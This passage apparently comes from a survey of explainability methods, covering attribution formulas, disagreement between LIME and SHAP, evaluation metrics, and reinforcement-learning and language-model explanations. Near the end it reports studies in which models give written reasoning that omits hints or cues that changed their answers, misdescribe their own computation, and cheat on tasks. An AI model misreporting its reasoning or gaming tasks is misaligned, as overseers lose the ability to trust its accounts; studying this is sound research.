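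The case is $x_0$, and $\xi$ is a random change to it, drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{Z}$ called the neighbourhood. As in LIME's formula, the loss $\ell$ measures how badly a simple model $g$ from the family $\mathcal{G}$ imitates the original model $f$. All eight methods in the table use linear models.

| Methods | Change to the case | What the simple model has to match |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | add random noise | outputs |
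| SmoothGrad, Vanilla Gradients | add random noise (almost none for Vanilla Gradients) | gradients |
| Integrated Gradients, Gradient × Input | shrink the whole input towards zero (only slightly for Gradient × Input) | gradients |
| LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion | switch features off, with a different weighting for each method | outputs |

Han and colleagues' formula resolves the conflict over Integrated Gradients, which one survey classified as a perturbation method and another as a gradient method. The formula covers both aspects, because the altered inputs belong to the neighbourhood and the gradients to the loss. It doesn't resolve the same conflict over DeepLIFT, because Han and colleagues list DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM among the methods that don't fit. DeepLIFT does belong to Lundberg and Lee's class, so the formulas overlap, but none of them contains all the others.

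The formula also separates two kinds of score that surveys call feature importance. Suppose a linear model raises its predicted risk of default by 0.02 for every thousand owed, and an applicant owes 12 thousand. SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients return 0.02, the model's weight. With a reference of zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input return 0.24, the weight times the applicant's debt. Han and colleagues found the same pattern when they explained 100 predictions of a linear model of life expectancy.

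They recommend methods that recover the weights when the data are continuous, because a simple model should match the original exactly whenever it can. Exact matching is a good test of how well the simple model imitates the original, but 0.24 is the better answer for an applicant who asks how much her debts added to her risk.

Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem, which states that if no simple model in the family can match the original everywhere, an explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood must be inaccurate in another. Choosing the best method therefore requires specifying which changes to the case matter. The theorem also gives one reason why methods can disagree about the same prediction.

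*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) continues this line of work with five mathematical choices, including what a feature's absence means, what the method compares the case with, and what path it follows between them. The survey compares methods by their axioms and treats a dispute over which of two explanations is correct as a choice between sets of axioms. This suits the example with two inputs, where the scores of 1 and ½ are each correct under their own definitions.

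### Features, training data and components

A bank could also ask which past applicants' records led its network to refuse people like this one, or which parts of the network produced the refusal. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers answer all these questions with the same techniques but work in separate communities with separate vocabularies. The table shows some of the paper's examples.

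| Technique | Input features | Training data | Model components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the item and measure the effect | occlusion | leave-one-out | causal tracing |
| Shapley values | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Add up gradients or effects along a path | Integrated Gradients | TracIn | attribution path patching |
| Fit a linear model | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

Leave-one-out retrains the model without one training example. Causal tracing disturbs a network's internal activity and then restores one component to see how much of the original output returns. Datamodels fit a linear model that predicts the output from which examples were in the training set, much as LIME fits one that predicts the output from features. Datamodels require training the model many times, whereas LIME only requires running a trained model many times.

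This scheme is looser than the formulas above. Zhang and colleagues note that LIME and Datamodels also count as perturbation methods, so someone still has to choose a row. They hypothesize, without proof, that function approximation might unify the methods for training data and components as it does for features. They also acknowledge methods that fit none of their techniques, such as sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to split a model's internal activity into more readable parts.

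Training data raise an extra problem when a learner's behaviour affects the data it sees later. If a researcher deletes one of the warehouse robot's early falls, they must decide whether to keep the rest of the training record the same, because the robot might have tried other aisles without that fall. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) treats this decision as a separate choice, alongside the unit that receives credit and the quantity to explain. Two methods that both score training data may therefore measure different things.

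### A formula for reinforcement learning

At least one framework of this kind covers reinforcement learning. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) uses the features of an agent's state to explain the agent's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour and predictions of those outcomes.

Their example is a self-driving car that follows road signs showing the direction and distance to its destination. At a junction where the left and right routes are equally long, the direction on the sign affects which way the car turns but not how far it travels, so it helps explain the car's behaviour but not the outcome. The distance on the sign may affect neither, but an observer could use it to predict the length of the trip. A survey that labels explanations of behaviour, outcome and prediction all as "local feature importance"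 would lose these differences.

For behaviour, the quantity to divide is the probability of an action $a$ in state $s$. The framework has to define that probability when the agent knows only the features in a set $C$:

$$\tilde{\pi}^a_s(C) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\pi(S,a) \mid S_C = s_C\bigr].$$

This is the probability that the policy $\pi$ gives to the action, averaged over the states the agent visits in which the known features have their current values. Beechey and colleagues considered retraining the agent on fewer features, but that agent would be solving a different problem. They also considered marking a feature as unknown with a special value, but an agent that never met this value in training would not have learned to treat it as missing.

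The definition matters because two agents can behave identically with full information and still need different explanations. Suppose two cars turn right at the junction, and each would choose at random if it saw no sign. One uses only the direction, so the direction is credited with the whole 0.5 increase in the probability of turning right. The other turns right if it sees either the direction or the distance, so each feature is credited with 0.25.

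Beechey and colleagues prove that only Shapley values divide an action's probability among the features in a way that satisfies four fairness axioms, which correspond to the standard ones from game theory. Earlier uses of Shapley values in the field are special cases of their framework, and none of them explained outcomes.

Calculating Shapley values exactly is rarely practical because the amount of computation doubles with every additional feature, as *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out. *ReShap* (2026) builds on the same way of removing features for agents with many features and several actions.

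The framework still covers only part of explainable reinforcement learning. It leaves out readable policies, such as short programs or trees, and clips of an agent's behaviour, because neither is a set of feature scores. Reward decomposition comes closer, since its parts add up to the total value as Shapley values add up to an output, but each part corresponds to a type of reward rather than a feature of the state.

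### Explanations without a shared formula

Counterfactual explanations don't give each feature a score, so they need their own mathematics. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) sets out axioms for them and proves that some are incompatible. For example, two of the axioms conflict for any non-empty explanation. One requires the explanation to be part of the original case, such as an applicant's "high debt". The other requires it to share nothing with that case, so that the applicant learns what to change.

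*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) connects two other families of methods. One names a set of features that is sufficient for the output, without scoring them, and the other gives features linear scores. The paper treats both within one framework and shows that their explanations coincide when no combination of weights can cancel another.

None of these formulas has a term for the person who receives the explanation. Han and colleagues concede that all human preferences are implicit in $\mathcal{G}$, the family of simple models, and that finding out which models belong there would take user studies. A uniqueness theorem doesn't guarantee that an explanation is useful either. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) finds that common local explanations reveal nothing about a model beyond its prediction unless the reader can assume that the model is simple or robust.

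Zhong includes the explanation's recipient in the General Framework for Generating Explanations (GFGE), a notation for procedures rather than a formula for scores. It breaks a method into operations and assigns each operation one of five roles: interpreting the data, reading the model, recording its outputs, running a post-hoc analysis, or selecting and presenting the findings. Arrows link each operation to those that use its results. Anyone using the framework also states the question, audience and context, and records the source, assumptions and limitations of every claim.

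This makes GFGE much broader than the mathematical frameworks. Zhong applies it to importance scores, counterfactuals, rules, concepts, arguments and explanations written by language models. It also handles some methods that don't fit a single label. Reading a rule in the bank's own tree counts as reading the model, while fitting a tree that imitates a network counts as post-hoc analysis. PIRL could count as both, because a post-hoc step constructs the program that drives the car and a person then reads that program.

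GFGE gives up proof for breadth, with no theorem about which explanations are faithful or unique, and a reader must still apply its rules for assigning roles. Zhong compared it with two other frameworks on three methods, but did all the coding alone and ran no user study. Zhong proposes that independent coders test the rules on unfamiliar methods. GFGE currently treats a whole interaction as a single output, so analyzing an agent that acts over many steps may require repeated passes or an extension of the framework.

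## What a category says about the quality of an explanation

LIME and Kernel SHAP have the same entries in most attribute schemes. A bank that needs feature scores for a refused applicant therefore has no basis in these schemes for choosing between them. The choice matters because methods with the same entries can give different answers.

### How often similar methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies who use methods such as LIME and SHAP. Of these, 22 almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 often find that the results conflict. Almost all of them thought the scores were not comparable, because LIME returns the weights of a linear model while SHAP divides up a probability. They instead compare which features rank highest,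 in what order and with what sign.

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Suppose a second method gives the refused applicant scores of 0.30 for debt, 0.12 for income and −0.05 for her short time in the job, whereas LIME gave 0.45, 0.10 and 0.15. The table compares the top three features of each explanation, ranked by absolute value.

| Measure | What it counts | Loan example |
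|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | features in both lists | 3 of 3 |
| Rank agreement | shared features in the same position | 1 of 3 |
| Sign agreement | shared features with the same sign | 2 of 3 |
| Signed rank agreement | shared features with the same position and sign | 1 of 3 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation between the rankings | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | pairs of features in the same order | 2 of 3 |

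Feature agreement is perfect here only because both lists contain every feature. The experiments by Krishna and colleagues have a milder version of this problem. One data set, COMPAS, describes criminal defendants by seven features, and the experiments compared the top five. Any two such lists share at least three features, and random lists would have an average feature agreement of 0.71.

The other data sets covered German loan applicants, news sentences and photographs. The six methods were LIME, Kernel SHAP and four that use gradients. Two of the models were collections of decision trees, which have no gradients, so the four could not run on them, as the category "gradient-based" implies. But the category predicted their results on the defendants and loan applicants poorly. Vanilla Gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients with Gradient × Input, but each method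 in one pair disagreed strongly with both methods in the other. Han and colleagues' formula separates the same two pairs.

The broad category worked better on news sentences. The gradient-based methods ranked words more like each other than like LIME or Kernel SHAP, although most pairs of methods placed fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. LIME and Kernel SHAP scored whole objects or regions, while the other two scored single pixels, which probably explains part of the gap. Agreement between two methods evidently depends on the data as well as the methods.

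Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 people conflicting explanations of COMPAS predictions and asked which they would rely on. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the cases that included it and Gradient × Input in only 7.0%. In about a third of cases they cited a method's theory or how recent it was, and in another third their own intuition about the features. In 23% they said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data, so they were choosing by category. The experiment did not show that this rule picks the more accurate explanation.

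Fourteen participants had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven followed personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and two used a measure such as fidelity. The paper's widely quoted figure of 86% without a principled approach therefore refers to 12 of these 14 people.

### Later tests and replies

Most later work confirms that similar methods can behave differently, and identifies the model as another cause. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, compared LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, which both use gradients to draw heat maps over an image. They trained three networks to classify chest X-rays and drew each map twice, before and after the last stage of training. They compared the earlier and later maps using intersection over union (IoU), the area both maps mark divided by the area at least one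 marks. They used only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both times, so a changed map could not simply reflect a corrected mistake.

| Network | IoU with LayerCAM | IoU with Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 has the most stable explanations with LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 has the most stable with Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting describe this as a complete reversal, but ResNet50V2 comes last with both methods. They recommend networks like DenseNet201, whose score hardly depends on the method, when predictive performance is equal. In their own test, however, DenseNet201 misclassified 6.4% of the images, while the other two networks misclassified 2.7%.

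*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) keeps the explanation method, SHAP, fixed and varies the model. Even models that make the same predictions can get different SHAP scores, so two banks using SHAP could refuse the same applicant and give her different reasons. Both explanations might be right, since the banks' models may work differently.

Explanations can also depend on how the data represent a feature. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measured how much the score for a person's age changes when ages are grouped into bins, and compared this shift with the noise from rerunning the method. The shift exceeded the noise in all six conditions for Kernel SHAP but in only two for LIME. This does not show that LIME is more stable, because a noisier method could hide a shift of the same size. Predictions changed class in at most 5.8% of cases, so stable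 predictions did not guarantee stable explanations.

Researchers have proposed different remedies for disagreement between explanation methods. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between methods to the model's training objective, with a weight the developer chooses. This may spare users some confusion, but it changes the model, and two methods can agree on a wrong explanation. *XALIGN* (2026) doesn't change the model. It treats agreement between TreeSHAP, Kernel SHAP and LIME as a sign of robustness, and disagreement as a reason to look closer. This seems a sensible way to direct attention, but TreeSHAP and Kernel SHAP both compute Shapley values, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between either of them and LIME.

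*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind a study's scores. Readers could then check whether two methods were designed to address the same question before worrying that their results differ.

### Testing what saliency maps seem to show

Researchers can test explanations of agents more directly, because they can change the agent's environment and see whether the explanation still holds. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that rested on saliency maps. Forty of these claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

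In the game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Saliency maps highlight the area around a gap in the wall, which suggests, according to a well-known claim, that the agent has learned to aim the ball through such tunnels. If so, the tunnel should stay highlighted wherever it is. Atrey and colleagues tested this in an editable version of the game. The highlighting grew weaker when they moved the bricks left and stronger when they moved them right. It also changed when they mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle together.

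The other two tests used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The maps highlighted the displayed score, which suggested that the agent used it as a guide. Atrey and colleagues altered the score in four ways, for example by resetting it to zero every few steps. The agent's performance suffered to different degrees, but the highlighting of the score over time stayed much the same. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in highlighting ranged from 0.04 to 0.27.

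The maps also seemed to highlight nearby enemies more. Across 1,000 frames, the highlighting of one of the five enemies weakened slightly with distance (correlation −0.28). When Atrey and colleagues moved that enemy themselves, the correlation was −0.03, so distance was probably not the cause.

Three kinds of saliency map, which use gradients, blur small areas or mask whole objects, had similar problems in tests on Amidar. Here the category does indicate something about quality, because saliency maps show where a change to the image affects the network, but not which concept the agent has learned. A better way of computing them would not remove that limit.

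The experiments cast more doubt on how people interpret the maps than on the maps themselves. In Breakout, an agent that had learned to aim only at tunnels on the right would produce much the same pattern, and the map would be accurate. Atrey and colleagues used only two games and one type of agent. However, their conclusion that saliency maps are good for suggesting hypotheses but not for confirming them does not depend on how common the problem is.

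### A benchmark for explanations of agents

*XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) provides a common test for methods that score the features of an agent's state. It includes six games with trained agents, ranging from Cart Pole, whose state has four features, to a commercial basketball game with 520. It also includes seven explanation methods for tabular states, five of which also handle images. Because the benchmark covers only feature scoring, it can compare LIME with Integrated Gradients, but it can't compare either of them with a readable policy or a decomposed reward.

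Four of its five metrics measure fidelity by changing features and observing the agent. Suppose an explanation ranks "wet floor" first among the warehouse robot's reasons for going the long way. If the test hides that feature and the robot enters the short aisle, the explanation scores well. Hiding a feature that the explanation ranks last should make no difference. The fifth measures stability, meaning how little the explanation changes when the state changes slightly.

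The result depends on how the benchmark hides a feature. It can replace the feature with zero, but in Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, an angle of zero means the pole is upright. The agent would then react to a balanced pole rather than to missing information.

Xiong and colleagues also used the benchmark to present their own method, TabularSHAP, which trains a collection of decision trees to imitate the agent and then explains the trees. The method can lose fidelity at either step, so it needs testing against the original agent.

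The benchmark involves no human participants. Xiong and colleagues argue that human evaluations vary with participants' skill, take time and money, and may favor explanations for being persuasive. Milani and colleagues, by contrast, had required human evaluation in both kinds of benchmark they proposed. A warehouse manager may be satisfied with an explanation that is false, and an explanation with a high fidelity score may not help her predict what the robot will do.

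### How researchers classify evaluations

In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim described three levels of evaluation for explanations. In application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do their real task with the explanation, such as doctors making a diagnosis. Human-grounded evaluation gives people a simplified task, such as predicting a model's output. Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a formal substitute for quality.

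*Unifying VXAI* covers only evaluation without people. It identifies 362 publications that propose a metric or a variant of one, and merges more than 400 metrics into 41 groups. It sorts the groups by three attributes: the quality they measure, the type of explanation they suit, and how far they interfere with the model or data.

The seven qualities are parsimony (the explanation is short), plausibility (it fits what people expect), coverage (the method has an explanation for every case), fidelity (the explanation reflects the model's real reasoning), continuity (similar cases get similar explanations), consistency (repeated runs give the same result) and efficiency (the computing time). The five types of explanation are feature attributions, concepts, examples, readable surrogate models and explanations in ordinary language.

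The third attribute has five levels:

| What the metric requires | Groups | Example |
|---|---|---|
| only the explanation and the input | 13 | size of the explanation |
| observing the model | 13 | match between a surrogate's outputs and the model's |
| changing the input | 7 | altering the features ranked as most important |
| changing the model | 6 | replacing the model's learned parameters with random ones |
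| a special data set or model | 2 | comparison with a known correct explanation |

A bank that can't retrain its network can immediately rule out most of the metrics on the last two levels. It can also use the output type of its explanation method to find metrics, because 25 of the 41 groups apply to feature attributions and only 21 to surrogate models, even counting those that would need adapting. Timing and scope, two of the most common attributes in surveys, help little in choosing how to test a method and even less in predicting how well it will do. The review leaves both out of its scheme because most metrics work, or could work, for intrinsic and post-hoc methods and for local and global ones.

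Fidelity has the most metrics. Eighteen groups of metrics measure it directly and three measure it in part, but researchers have not agreed on which is best. Metrics that remove features can mislead when the data are redundant. If a bank records an applicant's debt twice, removing one copy may not change the prediction, and a correct explanation would look wrong. The most popular group, with 119 references, compares explanations with known answers. When these answers come from people, the metric measures plausibility, because a model may not reason as people do.

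Few of the metrics have a threshold for a good score. *Unifying VXAI* recommends using several metrics and comparing the results with those of random explanations. It also warns that a metric is no longer a useful test once a method optimises for it, as many counterfactual methods do when they search for the smallest change.

### A card with measured results

Lago and colleagues' card for medical imaging combines descriptive information with quantitative criteria. The descriptive part lists the method's name, type and software, its intended audience, task and model, its known limitations, and the design of its validation. Much of this resembles the Explainability Fact Sheets. The quantitative part has four criteria: consistency, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness. Consistency here means that small changes to the image leave the explanation much the same. *Unifying VXAI* calls this property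 continuity.

The example compares two heat-map methods for a network that finds lesions in mammograms. Ablation CAM switches off parts of the network and observes the effect on the output. Eigen CAM finds the dominant pattern in the network's internal activity. Both methods are post-hoc, visual, and dependent on the network's internals. The test used 150 synthetic images, half of which contained a single lesion in a known position. The network was trained on lesions with a radius of 7 mm and detected them perfectly in fatty breast tissue, so the test used 5 mm lesions to make the task harder.

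| Criterion | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | vary the X-ray dose and rotate the image, in one example by 50 degrees | both methods' maps changed noticeably while the network's accuracy stayed stable |
| Plausibility | overlap between the map and the true lesion | clearly higher for Ablation CAM |
| Fidelity | randomise layers of the network, or hide the region marked most strongly | higher for Ablation CAM |
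| Usefulness | medical professionals work with and without the explanation | not part of the example |

The overlap is again an IoU. If a map marked 40 pixels and the lesion covered 30, with 20 in common, the score would be 20 / 50 = 0.4. A card could report this score next to the words "post-hoc heat map". A hospital choosing between the two methods could then compare how well their maps match the lesions, which it could not do from their shared category alone.

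The order of the tests is harder to defend. Lago and colleagues want methods to pass tests of consistency, plausibility and fidelity, in that order, before doctors spend time on them. But they describe a classifier that uses patient information in the image's background to tell sick patients from healthy ones. A faithful map would mark the background and fail on plausibility, so the procedure would discard the explanation that exposed the fault. Testing fidelity before plausibility would avoid this.

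One of their examples of high fidelity is also doubtful. Hiding the region that the heat map marked most strongly changed the map a lot but left the prediction as it was. Under the deletion test they describe, removing the most important part of an input should change the output the most, so the unchanged prediction is evidence against the map's fidelity.

### Grades in five tiers

In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) propose grades instead of scores. Their framework, TRUST, has five tiers, each requiring stronger evidence than the last. Tier 1 requires an accurate model and an explanation that is faithful and relevant to the task. Tier 2 requires review by independent experts, who preferably don't know which findings are genuine. Tier 3 requires stable results that different groups of people understand in the same way, and Tier 4 requires success on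 many data sets. Tier 5 requires someone to act on the explanation and confirm it in the real world, for example in a laboratory experiment.

| Method | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iRF, stable combinations of features from decision trees | robust | partial | robust | partial | robust |
| CD-T, influential parts of a language model | partial | partial | partial | partial | unaddressed |
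| SPEX, interactions between words in a prompt | partial | partial | unaddressed | partial | unaddressed |
| GCT, concepts that activate a brain region | partial | partial | partial | partial | robust |

GCT does better on Tier 5 than on any tier below it, so a method does not have to pass the tiers in order. They work more like five attributes with three values each. This is useful because an assessment that stopped at a partial result on Tier 1 would leave out GCT's record of testing its hypotheses on people in brain scanners.

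The grades need some caution, partly because Sanchez and Yu set no numerical thresholds. They also say that the development of iRF inspired the framework, so iRF's high marks are unsurprising, and Yu helped to develop all four methods. Part of iRF's evidence on Tier 5 is that earlier published experiments had confirmed 80% of 20 interactions it found in fruit flies. But this comparison with the literature already counts towards Tier 2, and Tier 5 calls for a new experiment. The study of a human heart disease is better evidence, because later laboratory experiments confirmed four of the five interactions iRF had suggested.

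### Whether fidelity can be an attribute

Lago and colleagues' card and the TRUST grades support the view that a classification should include measured properties. If a survey leaves them out, readers will instead judge a method's quality by its reputation or publication date, as many of Krishna and colleagues' participants did. Readers who see Sovrano and colleagues' stability score of 1 out of 5 for LIME at least know to rerun the method before trusting a result.

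Elangovan and Ting's results support the opposite view. Stability depended on the combination of LayerCAM and InceptionV3 rather than on either alone. They also cite LATEC, a benchmark of 17 methods and 20 metrics in which conflicting metrics made the rankings unreliable. Han and colleagues' "no free lunch" theorem also supports this view, because it ties accuracy to a neighbourhood. A fidelity of 0.8 for LIME would have no clear meaning unless the entry also listed the model, data, settings and metric.

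Elangovan and Ting argue that nobody has established criteria for matching methods to networks, so even a careful user has no established basis for picking the one method best suited to a given network and measuring only that. Such criteria would have to come from many measurements across methods and models, which is a reason to record those measurements.

Some aspects of quality depend only on the method. The path through the bank's small tree is always faithful, and exact Shapley values always have local accuracy. These guarantees follow from a method's definition, so a framework can list them as attributes alongside timing and scope, for example by recording whether the explanation can differ from the model.

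Measured results fit better in a separate table, with one row per test instead of one per method. Each row would give the method and its settings, the model, the data, the metric and the score, plus the participants for tests of usefulness. A bank could then look up how LIME performed on loan data with networks like its own. If LIME had scored badly for stability on every model tested, its entry in a survey could fairly include that result. If the scores ranged from 0.2 to 0.9, the entry could give the range.

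## Applying the attributes to language models

Researchers designed most of these schemes for classifiers and for agents that play games or steer vehicles. A large language model instead continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Researchers trying to explain it can study the prompt, the network's internal activity, the documents it learned from or the text it writes about its own reasoning.

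The old attributes still work for methods that analyze the prompt. For example, LIME can remove words from a prompt, and it is still post-hoc, local and usable on any model. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the old definitions of timing and scope, and classifies most techniques for language models as post-hoc. Methods that analyze something other than the prompt are harder to classify.

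### Five methods and their rows

Probing trains a small classifier, called a probe, to detect a property in a language model's activations, which are the numbers its units produce as it processes a text. If the model has to add 36 and 59, for example, a probe might detect that the first number is close to 36. This would show that the model contains this information, but not that the model uses it.

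A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of features, ideally with one meaning each. In its basic form, it approximates the activations $h$ by

$$h \approx b + \sum_i a_i d_i .$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction that represents feature $i$, $a_i$ is the feature's strength, and $b$ is a constant. Training keeps almost all the strengths at zero for any given token. Researchers work out what a feature means from the texts that activate it.

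A circuit is a group of components that together produce some behaviour. An attribution graph shows how features influence one another and the output for a particular prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a graph from Lindsey and colleagues' study of how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku solves 36 + 59. Some features acted like a lookup table for adding "something near 36 to something near 60", while others did the calculation.

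Training-data attribution estimates how much individual training documents contributed to an output. Some versions use gradients to estimate a document's effect, while simpler tools search the training data for passages that match the output word for word.

Many models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. For this sum, a model might write that 6 + 9 is 15 and that it carries the 1.

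| Method | Timing | Scope | Works on | Form of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | post-hoc | unclear | models with accessible activations | numerical |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | post-hoc | unclear | models with accessible activations | numerical, usually with a description in words |
| Attribution graph | post-hoc | local | models with accessible internals | graph |
| Training-data attribution | post-hoc | usually local | models with accessible training data | examples |
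| Chain of thought | disputed | local | models that can write out steps | textual |

### Features and circuits

A feature for numbers near 36 may be active in many texts, so describing it doesn't explain any one output. It doesn't explain the whole model either, because a large model can have millions of features. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) keeps the distinction between local and global and adds one between comprehensive and partial. Under both, the description of the feature is global and partial, which is accurate, although nearly every finding about a large model is partial.

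Schwalbe and Finzel's taxonomy accommodates features better because it lists a model's inner representations as a possible object of explanation. Features are difficult to classify when scope is used to record both how many cases an explanation covers and what it is about.

Circuits vary in scope. The graph for 36 + 59 explains one token, while an induction circuit works on any repeated pattern. In "ABABA", some of its parts locate an earlier "A" and others locate the token after it, which leads the model to predict "B". A survey that labels circuits "global" describes induction circuits correctly, but not graphs that explain a single token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that most current methods for discovering circuits explain the generation of a specific token.

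Calling a method model-agnostic does not show whether a user can apply it to a given language model. A training-data attribution tool that searches the training data for matching passages counts as model-agnostic because it does not use the network's internals, but a company that rents a model without access to its training data cannot use the tool. For language models, it is more informative to record what access a method needs: outputs, activations, gradients or training data.

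### Whether written reasoning is intrinsic or post-hoc

A chain of thought comes from the model itself, which suggests "intrinsic", but a large language model is not understandable by its own form. "Post-hoc" fits no better, since no separate procedure produces the text and the answer doesn't yet exist when the model writes it. Authors have placed it in at least five ways:

| Source | Placement of written reasoning | Basis for the placement |
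|---|---|---|
| *CRAFT* | "pre-hoc" | the reasoning precedes the answer |
| *Opening the Black Box* | frequently a post-hoc rationalisation | the reasoning may not drive the answer |
| Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues | ante-hoc, if it counts as "self-rationalizing outputs" | design or training builds the explanation in |
| Atakishiyev and colleagues | local, "explain-then-predict" | the reasoning concerns one output and precedes it |
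| Madsen and colleagues | self-explaining, a paradigm of its own | one model produces both the answer and the explanation |

*CRAFT* (2026), which applies language models to mobile networks, gives the clearest argument for a new value. For an input $x$, reasoning $t$ and answer $y$, the model generates text with probability

$$p(t, y \mid x) = p(t \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, t).$$

The answer can therefore depend on the reasoning, whereas LIME computes its weights after the prediction they explain, so they can't affect it. But the formula also allows the model to ignore the reasoning $t$ and answer from the input $x$ alone. *CRAFT* keeps reasoning only if the correct label can be recovered from the reasoning and the input together. This filter removes some bad explanations, but it can't show that the answer depends on the reasoning if the input alone would have been enough.

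Experiments have shown that models sometimes reach their answers by routes other than their written reasoning. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, describes tests by Turpin and colleagues in which irrelevant cues, such as the order of multiple-choice options, changed a model's answer. The written reasoning supported the new answer without mentioning the cue. Chen and colleagues put a suggested answer in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged this hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%, according to Barez and colleagues' paper on chain of thought. In a study by Chua and Evans, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time. An entry would therefore have to name the test as well as the model, as with LIME's fidelity.

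When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1 and left out the lookup-table features it had used. Barez and colleagues count this as a failure of chain of thought, but the model gave this account after answering. The example shows that explanations written after an answer can be wrong, so it is weaker evidence about reasoning written before the answer.

There is also evidence that written steps can matter. A model may need them to solve hard problems, and Baker and colleagues found that they revealed agents cheating on their tasks. But better results alone don't prove that the content of the steps matters. Pfau and colleagues got models to solve more problems by adding meaningless tokens such as dots, which gave the models more computation without any written reasoning.

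*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) defines a method as intrinsic if its interpretable parts lie on the model's critical computation path, so that changing them directly changes the output. Experiments can check whether a method meets this definition. For written reasoning, the result depends on the question. Lanham and colleagues deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from an explanation of why the square root of 144 is 12, and the model still answered 12. That step would not count as intrinsic, but a step in a long proof might. Deletion is an imperfect test, because it can produce text unlike anything the model would write, and the answer may change for that reason.

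Written reasoning can pass the test and still be incomplete, because the answer can depend on both the written steps and a hint that doesn't appear in them. A classification therefore needs to record separately whether the answer depends on the text and whether the text gives all the important causes.

Many researchers skip these checks. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers with terms such as "chain-of-thought" in the abstract, most of them from mid-2024 to mid-2025, and used GPT-4o to classify excerpts. In 217 of the papers, the method or a safety argument relied on the reasoning faithfully describing the model's computation. The share was higher in medicine (14 of 35 papers), though that sample is small.

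The problem also arises for text that doesn't come from the model's own answer. A natural language autoencoder is trained to describe a network's activations in words from which the activations can be reconstructed. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that this objective doesn't require an accurate description, just as training for correct answers doesn't require accurate reasoning. Fluent text can mislead people whether it comes from an autoencoder or a chain of thought, though only the autoencoder is clearly post-hoc. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers calls a chain of thought "pre-interpreted" because it already consists of statements in ordinary language. This makes it easier to read than a feature, but doesn't make it more likely to be true.

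### How recent surveys divide the field

Most surveys of language models still use some of the older attributes, though usually not all. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), which covers the origins of training data, still describes explanation methods by timing, scope and whether they work on any model. The surveys below make more changes to these attributes.

| Survey | Older attributes in its main division | Left out of that division | Added |
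|---|---|---|---|
| Atakishiyev and colleagues | scope | timing, applicable models | order of explanation and answer |
| Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues | scope, timing, applicable models | form of output | opacity at scale; understanding, usefulness and faithful reasoning |
| Gao and colleagues | timing | scope, applicable models, form of output | five ways to design a readable model |
| Barez and colleagues' survey | none | all four | use of internals, strength of causal evidence |

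*Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) divides the field into local explainability and mechanistic interpretability, and treats "mechanistic" as another name for "global". The local category contains natural-language explanations, chains of thought, feature scores and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model consults outside documents before answering. But the paper defines a local explanation much as LIME does, as a simpler function that approximates the model near one input. Chains of thought and cited documents are not such functions, so the definition would exclude half of the paper's examples.

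*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) instead lists local, global and mechanistic as three separate levels. To match its "global" category with Atakishiyev and colleagues', a reader must first remove the circuits from theirs. Neither arrangement has a good place for the graph of 36 + 59, which is both local and mechanistic.

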